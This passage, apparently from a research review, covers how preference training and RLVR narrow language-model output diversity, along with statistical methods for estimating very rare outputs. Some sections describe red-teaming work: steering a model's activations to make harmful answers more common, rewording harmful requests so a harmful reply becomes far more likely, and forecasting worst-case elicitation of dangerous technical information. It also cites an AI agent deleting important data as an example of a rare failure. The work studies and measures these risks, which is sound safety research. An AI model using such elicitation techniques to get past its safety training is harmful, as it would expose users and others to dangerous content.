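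Sharpening doesn't require typicality bias, since even a slight preference among raters can cause it. In the usual kind of reward model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log odds that people prefer one to the other. If 57% of people prefer the first answer, the difference is about 0.3. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of the first answer by e³, or about 20. Two answers that were equally likely before post-training then appear 95% and 5% of the time.

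The KL penalty limits how far post-training moves the model from its starting distribution, but it does little to preserve rare answers. Deleting a group of answers that holds 5% of the probability, and rescaling the rest, adds only −ln 0.95, or 0.05 nats, to the reverse KL, although it would make the forward KL infinite. At β = 0.1, this increase in the reverse KL lowers the objective by as much as losing 0.005 of reward.

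### What preference training did to real models

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early controlled comparison of supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-N sampling, on tasks that included summarisation. RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to inputs unlike the training data, but its outputs were less diverse. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low output entropy and lost calibration among the known limitations of models trained with RLHF. These results are from models that are now several generations old, though the training objective tested is the one in the formula above.

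In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether preference training narrows the range of concepts a model expresses. They compared five pairs of open models, each with 7 billion parameters. In most pairs, both models had been trained to follow instructions, but only one had then gone through preference training. They asked each model which colour it associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and simulated 150 people by changing the prompt or the temperature. Each simulated person answered twice. Real people agree with themselves more than with one another, and the measure of diversity is based on the gap between these two levels of agreement.

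Human participants scored 15.82 on the measure, and every model scored lower. Preference training reduced the models' scores by 0.495 on average. This effect is statistically clear but only about 3% of the human score, so most of the shortfall probably has other causes. For the Gemma models, however, the preference-trained version was more diverse at some temperatures.

In a second task, Murthy and colleagues asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and used a clustering method to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of a given animal or politician. The average estimate for people was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Preference training lowered the models' estimates by 0.079, and only a few models without this training reached the human level. Unlike people, hardly any models showed more variety about politicians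 than about animals.

This is weaker evidence about base models than it may appear. Only one of the five pairs included a base model, Llama 2, and Murthy and colleagues dropped its results from both tasks because too many of its answers were invalid. The remaining pairs compare two kinds of post-trained model. Four of the five preference-trained models learned from another AI's preferences rather than people's, so the taste of human raters can explain their loss of diversity only if the AI raters shared it. The colour measure also doesn't test how closely a model reproduces the human distribution, because a model could match the overall mix of human colour choices exactly without giving each simulated person stable opinions.

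Changing the prompt raised diversity on the colour task about three times as much as changing the temperature did, but the most effective prompts were irrelevant sentences and scrambled words, not descriptions of a person. For the fitness ideas in the previous section, by contrast, personas brought GPT-4o up to the human range. Those personas described individuals in detail, whereas Murthy and colleagues filled in a template with a race, gender, home town, age and occupation, which may explain little about why a person associates optimism with yellow.

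### Asking for a distribution

If preference training has only made typical answers more likely, the model should still be able to produce the others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tried to recover them with a prompt they call verbalized sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The user, or a program, then picks a joke at random according to the stated probabilities. The reasoning is that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but when asked for a distribution it gives the most typical distribution, which contains several jokes. In creative writing, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request.

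The probabilities may contribute little to this. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain instruction to list all the answers to a question. The share of possible answers covered, with up to 100 answers allowed, was:

| | Llama, 8 billion parameters | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, in the user's prompt | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| With probabilities, in the user's prompt | 93.8% | 87.2% |
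| Plain instruction, in the system prompt | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| With probabilities, in the system prompt (the original method) | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Asking for probabilities helped the Llama model. It made GPT-4o worse with the instruction in one position and slightly better with it in the other. The instruction's position usually mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities. The method probably helps because it puts many answers into one output, so the model can condition each answer on the earlier ones and avoid repeating them.

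Either way, a different prompt recovers the missing answers, as it did with the fitness ideas. But a list of 100 answers does not restore the base model's distribution, because the probabilities a model writes down need not match the frequencies in human text.

### Crossing pass@k curves

RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic checker. The model generates several answers to each problem, the checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Most experiments use mathematics problems or programming tasks in which the code must pass tests. A correct solution to these can be rare under the base model without contradicting any consensus, so the experiments concern rare outputs in general rather than unorthodox opinions.

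Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set with probability 0.01 per try. After RLVR, the model solves half of the problems with probability 0.8 per try and never solves the rest.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Pass@10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Pass@69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pass@256 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The post-trained model is 40 times better than the base model for a user who samples one answer, but the two perform equally at 69 samples. The base model is much better for a user who can sample 256 answers and check them.

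Pass@256 cannot show whether the lost problems have become impossible or just harder. If the trained model solved the second half with probability 0.0001, a hundredfold reduction, its pass@256 would be 0.51, compared with 0.50 if those problems had become impossible. But with 30,000 samples per problem, it would solve about 95% of that half.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It covers six mathematics benchmarks and makes similar comparisons for programming and for problems with images. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but their starting models overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds.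 On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

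Lower randomness doesn't fully explain the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output had as much entropy as the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both were given many attempts per problem. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, had the opposite effect. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

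### Whether RLVR extends a model's reach

From these results, Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR, as developers then practised it, gives a model no new reasoning abilities, and that the base model's abilities limit those of the trained model. On a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. The trained model's solutions also had about the same perplexity under the base model as the more probable of the base model's own solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

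One objection is that the training was too short or too narrow, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported in *ProRL* (2025) that it can. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. It beat its starting model over a wide range of k and solved some tasks that the starting model never solved, however many attempts they gave it. However, the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so it was not a base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RLVR can also take a model beyond its base when the problems follow a planned order, called a curriculum.

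Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make a different objection in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They argue that a fall in average pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new, because most standard RLVR training is on problems where pass@256 cannot rise. Training typically draws eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 samples would almost certainly include a correct answer. More training on the problem can still raise pass@1, but it can only lower pass@256, by concentrating probability on the solutions the model already favours.

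Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open base model for mathematics, on about 7,500 problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the problems, pass@1 (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained another version only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, its pass@256 ended above the base model's on both benchmarks. Versions trained only on problems with more correct answers did progressively worse.

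A model can learn from a problem even when all eight of its sampled answers are wrong. Training has no correct answer to reinforce, so it only makes the wrong ones less likely. The probability they lose goes to other answers, some of which are correct. Many of these problems were also within the model's reach. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails eight times in a row with probability 0.66, yet its pass@256 is almost exactly 1.

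Chen, Zheng and colleagues also tracked individual problems through ordinary RLVR. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 held-out problems. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of these problems at least once.

Many of these 70 could be due to chance. A model that solves a problem with probability 0.002 has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, even with no training in between. Chen, Zheng and colleagues consider chance unlikely when a problem has five or more correct answers, and only three of the 70 did. The evidence for losses is stronger. By the end of training, the model failed every attempt on 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, and the base model had solved 32 of those 152 at least five times. At that point, the trained model could solve only 38 of the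 265.

The experiment on problems without successes is therefore better evidence of gains than tracking individual problems. It undermines the claim that RLVR cannot raise pass@256 above the base model's. However, it used one 7-billion-parameter model and one run per method.

The two sides also disagree partly because they use "can" differently. Yue and colleagues describe the trained model's solutions as already present in the base model's distribution, which is true of any string if any nonzero probability counts. But training that raises a solution's frequency from once in a million attempts to once in a hundred gives users something new. Both groups measure the range between these cases, up to a few hundred or a thousand samples. In that range, ordinary RLVR makes many correct answers more likely but makes a larger number of formerly solvable problems unsolvable.

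RLVR usually raises pass@1 partly by teaching the model to put its answer where it will be graded, which is not an improvement in reasoning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues counted a response as correct if a boxed expression anywhere in it matched the solution, and this more lenient rule raised the base model's score on every benchmark.

### The filtered base model

Nothing about rewarding correctness requires a loss of diversity. Dymetman explains this with a distribution called the filtered base model. To construct it, take the base model's distribution, remove every wrong answer and rescale the rest. Anyone can sample from it by drawing answers from the base model until one passes the check. The following example uses Dymetman's numbers for a problem with three correct answers:

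| | Base model | Filtered base model | Model with one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Correct answer B | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Correct answer C | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse KL from the base model | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

The filtered base model doubles the probability of every correct answer, which preserves their proportions. The model with one answer no longer produces B or C. Both models always receive a reward of 1, so training that rewards only correctness does not favor either one.

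Among distributions with the same expected reward, a KL penalty favors the one closest to the base model. Every correct answer has the same reward, so the optimal distribution multiplies each one's base-model probability by the same factor. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, this distribution approaches the base model's with incorrect answers filtered out. In theory, then, RLVR with a KL penalty does not sharpen the distribution among correct answers, unlike preference training, where the reward differs between acceptable answers.

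In practice the penalty gives very little protection. At β = 0.001, the filtered base model's advantage over the model with one answer is 0.001 × (2.30 − 0.69), or 0.0016, so an accuracy gain of 0.2 percentage points would outweigh the loss of B and C. Yue and colleagues tried a penalty of this strength and found that pass@128 was much lower than without it. Many developers leave the penalty out.

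Another problem, according to Dymetman, is that a network may be unable to represent the filtered base model. A network can write one correct answer reliably by learning the next token at each step, but keeping all correct answers in their original proportions requires coordinating the choices at every step. In Dymetman's example, a sequence of three digits from 0 to 2 is correct if its first and last digits match. The model predicts each digit from only the previous one, so it cannot use the first digit to predict the last.

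At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the previous digit. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The same kind of model could have stayed much closer to the filtered base model, but the version with the lowest forward KL from it was right only 39% of the time, barely better than the base model's 35%. When a model is too limited to be both accurate and diverse, RLVR trains it to be accurate rather than diverse. It is unclear how often this limit matters for large networks, which can use everything they have written so far.

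### Losing a correct method by chance

Training may not reach the filtered base model even when the model being trained can represent it. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated RLVR on a table of 300 possible answers. Two groups of answers were correct, representing two ways of solving the problem. In one set of runs, the groups were equally likely at the start, but each update used only 8, 16 or 32 sampled answers. If one group happened to appear more often in a sample, training reinforced it more, and it then appeared more often in the next sample.

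In 832 of 900 runs, including some where the groups began at different sizes, one group fell below an average of one answer per sample within 1,000 updates. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered in the next 200 updates. This resembles how the rare bird disappeared in repeated training on generated text, except that here each chance imbalance makes further imbalance more likely. The table leaves out one effect present in a real network, where training on one solution also changes the probability of others that share its steps.

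### Training that preserves diversity

Chen, Zheng and colleagues turned their analysis into a training method called Bayesian Boundary Gating. From the number of correct answers among the eight samples, it estimates how much a problem could still add to pass@16. Problems with no correct answers get 67% of the weight and those with one get 23%. The method ignores problems with four or more. They compared it with the method it builds on, which reduces the weight of correct answers but trains on every problem. Each cell shows pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent:

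| | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| All problems, 20 passes | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| All problems, stopped after 5 passes | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

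The new method kept most of the gain in pass@1 and lost nothing at pass@256. On three of the benchmarks it only preserved what the base model could already do. The increase on AIME 2025 is larger, but it amounts to three more problems solved out of 30. Simply stopping after five passes recovered much of the loss on the two middle benchmarks, which suggests that training for too long causes a good part of it.

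Li and colleagues instead store the base model's solutions. Before training, they draw 128 answers to each problem, keep the correct ones and select a varied subset. During RLVR, they train on a stored solution again whenever it has become less likely than it was under the base model. Averaged over six benchmarks, the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters were:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
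| Base model | 20.9% | 44.2% |
| Standard RLVR | 24.8% | 45.4% |
| RLVR with stored solutions | 24.9% | 46.9% |

The improvement is small, and eight samples are too few to test for the losses that Yue and colleagues found. Storing solutions also cannot help with problems the base model never solved in those 128 attempts.

Keeping alternatives available can also improve accuracy. *DyJR* (2026) stores correct answers from the last few training steps and penalises the model for drifting from them. Over three runs on six mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 34.1% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for standard RLVR. Lengthening the memory from 8 steps to 64 reduced the average to 30.9%, so the benefit came from keeping recent alternatives available, not from preserving the base model's distribution.

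## Estimating outputs too rare to appear in a sample

Even 256 samples per problem will almost never reveal an answer that a model gives once in ten million attempts. A service that handles a billion queries would produce that answer about 100 times, yet a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.99% chance of missing it. If the test shows no cases, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%, a bound about 30,000 times the true rate.

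Most researchers who estimate the rates of very rare outputs are interested in harmful ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open chat models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always output the most probable token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

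The probability of a single text is easy to compute exactly, but a harmful answer can take a vast number of forms. Even GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens, too many to add up, so the total probability of a harmful answer has to be estimated. This total describes the model's output, unlike the missing mass, which concerns what the training data lack.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws samples from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which the rare output is common, and then corrects for the change. Each sample x that contains the output gets a weight of p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p is its probability under the original distribution and q is its probability under the proposal. The estimated probability of the output is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples. This estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce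 every version of the output that the original distribution can.

Suppose a model makes a certain error in two wordings, with a total probability of 10⁻⁷, and compare two proposals:

| | Original model | Even proposal | Uneven proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of wording A | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 0.4999 |
| Probability of wording B | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| Weight of each A | | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
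| Weight of each B | | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |

With the even proposal, about 500 of 1,000 samples contain the error, and each of those has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The estimate is therefore 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ / 1,000, or 10⁻⁷, with a standard error of about 3% of that value. Plain sampling would need about 10 billion samples for the same precision.

The uneven proposal also produces the error half the time, but in 90% of runs of 1,000 samples, wording B never appears. The estimate is then about 2 × 10⁻⁸, a fifth of the true value. In most of the remaining runs, B appears once, and its large weight raises the estimate to about 8 × 10⁻⁷, eight times the true value. The average over many runs is correct, but someone who did only three or four would probably get similar estimates that were all far too low.

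Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a good proposal has to raise the probability of every version of the output by about the same factor. This is hard for long texts because the weight of a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A ratio of only 1.1 per token grows to nearly 14,000 over 100 tokens.

### Searching inputs and extrapolating from activations

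Wu and Hilton first stated the problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (October 2024). They drew inputs at random and always took the model's most probable token as its output, so that only the inputs were random. The task was to estimate how often the output would be a particular token.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests estimation methods on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python and jumbled English words. The reference values come from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind. The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could use roughly 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) model calls. With that budget, plain sampling would usually produce no instances of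 the target token.

Two methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that lead to the target token. The simpler one uses gradients to find which input tokens raise the target's logit, then makes those tokens more likely at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and accepting or rejecting each change so that it mostly visits inputs that give the target a high logit. This second method can find combinations of tokens that raise the logit only when they appear together.

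The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to its internal values, and calculate how much of that distribution would give the target the highest logit. This works without finding an input that produces the target. The simplest version uses the target's logit minus the highest logit. If this difference averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of reaching it under a normal distribution is about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

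Quadratic logit decomposition, the more elaborate version, splits the model's last internal vector into a part along one important direction and a remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and combines each first part with every remainder, so 65,000 real vectors yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − ln r − 1. It is zero for a perfect estimate, and about 1.5 for one that is either just under 4 times too low or 11 times too high. The averages over the eight kinds of input were:

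| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and its random-walk version did better than the other version on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. But the errors were still large, even after Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs to fit the reference values.

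They remain interested in activation extrapolation because estimating an output's probability can be easy even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives its probability.

### Multilevel splitting

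Another approach breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score that measures how close a sample comes to the event, such as the gap between logits. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁷, it could go as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 samples and set a threshold that the best 100 reach. The probability of reaching it is about 0.1.
2. Discard the other 900, and refill the set by copying the survivors and altering the copies at random. Reject any alteration that takes a copy below the threshold.
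3. Set a higher threshold that the best 100 of the new set reach, and repeat.
4. If 100 of the 1,000 samples show the event itself after six thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.1, or 10⁻⁷.

This takes thousands of samples plus the compute for the alterations, whereas plain sampling would need ten million samples to produce one case on average. The method's weakness is that it needs a score for how close each run came to the rare output, and some outputs have no natural score. Yang, Mittal and colleagues give the example of an AI agent deleting important data. It is clear afterwards whether the agent did so, but not how close the other runs came.

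*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. This behaviour has an obvious score, the length of the answer. The method needs only a model's replies, so the study could include two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to the internal vectors of Wu and Hilton's three transformers. They kept the best 40% of 2,000 vectors at each threshold, so reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 thresholds. To decide which alterations were plausible, they fitted a distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution to vectors from ordinary inputs. Any error in that fit affects the estimate, and some of the vectors counted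 may not correspond to any possible input.

### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

Parulekar and Liu also argue that the usual error measures are unsuitable for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Squared error depends on the absolute size of a mistake, so mistakes about the rarest outputs barely affect it. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and a method returns zero, the squared error is 10⁻¹⁸, a million times smaller than the squared error from overestimating a probability of 10⁻⁵ by 10%.

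Squaring the difference between logarithms fixes this but favors underestimates when the forecaster is uncertain. If a forecaster thinks a probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, the overall chance of the event is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, but reporting 10⁻⁷ gives the lowest expected log error. The Itakura–Saito loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the honest estimate has the lowest expected loss, but like the log error it is infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton avoided the infinities by rescaling each method's outputs, but they chose the scale using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

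Parulekar and Liu's alternative, the shifted-power Bregman loss, is

∫ (t − truth) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from the truth to the estimate.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α controls whether underestimates cost more than overestimates. Without ε, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss and α = 0 gives half the squared error, while α = 1.5 treats an estimate ten times too low the same as one ten times too high. To average over outputs of different rarity, they multiply each loss by the true probability to the power α − 2, which makes it depend almost entirely on the relative error. With α = 1.5 and their value of ε, the losses compare as follows:

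| | Squared error | Itakura–Saito | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth 10⁻⁵, estimate 10% too high | 10⁻¹² | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Truth 10⁻⁹, estimate ten times too high | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Truth 10⁻⁹, estimate ten times too low | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Truth 10⁻⁹, estimate zero | 10⁻¹⁸ | infinite | 30 |

The best method depended on the choice of loss. At α = 1.5, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the decomposition beat splitting because it tends to overestimate and that loss penalizes underestimates heavily. Importance sampling, which had performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, often returned zero for the rarest tokens and scored badly without the rescaling. For the one-layer model on Python inputs ending in a colon, the losses at α = 1.5 were 6 for splitting,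 58 for the decomposition, and 127 and 279 for the two kinds of importance sampling.

A developer checking for a catastrophic failure may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate its probability, so no single ranking of methods suits every purpose. The reference values are also imprecise for the lowest probabilities. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 2³² samples, which gives its reference value a standard error of about 48%.

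### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Predicting single tokens after random strings is very different from how people use models. Several groups have since estimated the probability of whole answers to one fixed prompt, where the randomness comes from sampling.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They cut a story at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version based on its readability score. Finally, they reweighted the resulting stories to match the original model.

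Angell and colleagues use an altered copy of the model as the proposal. They add a vector to its activations that makes harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model relative to its probability under the altered copy. For harmful answers with probabilities around 10⁻⁴, this method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

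Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by training the altered copy to produce the event more often, while limiting how far it departs from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small and a Gemma model with about 2.6 billion parameters. For events defined by the appearance of certain tokens, with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability. In the same tests, Dorman and colleagues' method found no cases of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

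Plain sampling ignores the probabilities of the tokens it does not draw. Using them as well can make estimates more precise, even without a better proposal distribution. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, and report much less variable estimates of rare events with a similar amount of computation.

### Forecasting from a small set of queries

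An estimate for one prompt is of little use for a service that receives millions of different ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this by extrapolating from a small set of test queries to a much larger number from the same source. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. They then forecast the highest p among the larger number of queries.

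One forecasting method takes p, the probability that a query produces the output in question, and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score decreases linearly with the score once the score is high enough. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it. The forecast for the highest p among n queries is the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, converted back to a probability.

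Suppose the fitted line puts the top query in 100 at p = 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 at p = 10⁻⁴. Between them, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Because the line is straight, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is p = 0.002 for the top query in 10,000 and p = 0.017, or about one answer in 60, for the top query in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous technical information, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 subjects. They used two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which assumes the scores of all queries follow a normal distribution.

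| | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p: average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest p: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold: average error, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one case in up to 500,000 queries: average error, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal model does worse because its shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the extremes. The extreme-value forecasts are also rough. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Because the fit relies on only ten scores, it is sensitive to which queries are in the test set. Increasing the test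 set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error by 0.68 powers of ten.

For most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. Other sentences with the same content didn't count. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate. Angell and colleagues' estimates can be used to measure p for all harmful answers at once with less computation. They made these estimates for 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests and found that 30% of the rewordings were enough to forecast the worst cases among the rest.

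### What the estimates leave out

These forecasts all assume that future queries will resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test them on queries that differ, and even small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a rare output. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 1.4 × 10⁻³ with the worst rewording, 10,000 times higher.

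Methods that reach very small probabilities tend to use artificial inputs. Wu and Hilton use random strings of tokens. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from random numbers, and caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how common a behaviour is in actual use. OpenAI has estimated rates on conversations resembling real ones, but Eshra and colleagues point out that this approach loses precision for sufficiently rare events.

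A tester also has to define the behaviour before estimating its probability. The definition can be a target token, a threshold on a score, or the verdict of a language model that judges each answer and sometimes makes mistakes. None of these methods can estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has thought to define. Even for a defined behaviour, a proposal may miss one of the ways it can happen, as the uneven proposal did with wording B.

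An accurate estimate of a model's probability for an output does not show whether that probability matches the training distribution. The two can differ widely for harmful outputs. Dorman and colleagues note that undesirable outputs are often frequent in freshly trained models and become rare only through post-training, so many outputs that are rare for a chat assistant may be common in the text it learned from. Checking the match also requires the output's probability under the training distribution. Researchers could estimate both probabilities for an artificial language like LeBrun and colleagues' by running importance sampling on the teacher and the student, but they have no such teacher for human writing.

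## Arguments that language models cannot depart far from consensus

An output can be extremely rare without contradicting anyone, like the sentence about a pond full of Diet Coke. Measurements of rare outputs therefore cannot settle whether a language model can depart from what most of its training text says. Several writers argue that it cannot, but they mean different things by this, and each version needs different evidence:

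| Claim about far-from-consensus outputs | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model gives them zero probability | A single example |
| They are possible but too improbable to matter | An example within an affordable number of samples, from a prompt that does not contain the idea |
| The model cannot tell the good ones from the bad | Better-than-chance success at separating minority views that later proved right from those that proved wrong |
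| Nothing in the training text points towards them | A discovery by a model whose training text all dates from before anyone had made it |

The claim that language models give zero probability to outputs far from consensus is false for any model with a softmax, unless truncation removes a token that the output needs. The claim that such outputs are too improbable means little without a specified prompt and number of samples. A fair test of whether a model can recognise good ideas must use disputes in which most of the text was wrong, because otherwise the model could succeed by repeating the majority view. The claim that models are limited by what they were trained on is about the training data more than the model, since the same limit would apply to a person who had read only the same text. Researchers have begun to test this claim using models trained only on text from before a chosen historical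 date.

### Cropley's ceiling on creativity

In *The Cat Sat on the …?* (2025), David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, derives a limit on language models' creativity from a formula that defines creativity as effectiveness times novelty, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Cropley argues that a model's probable words are the effective ones and its improbable words are the novel ones, so novelty equals one minus effectiveness. Creativity is then E × (1 − E), where E is effectiveness, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at E = 0.5. According to *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* (Dolan, 2025), this limit puts models at the level of a human amateur. Cropley told the University of South Australia (2025) that expert-level creativity would require a new architecture.

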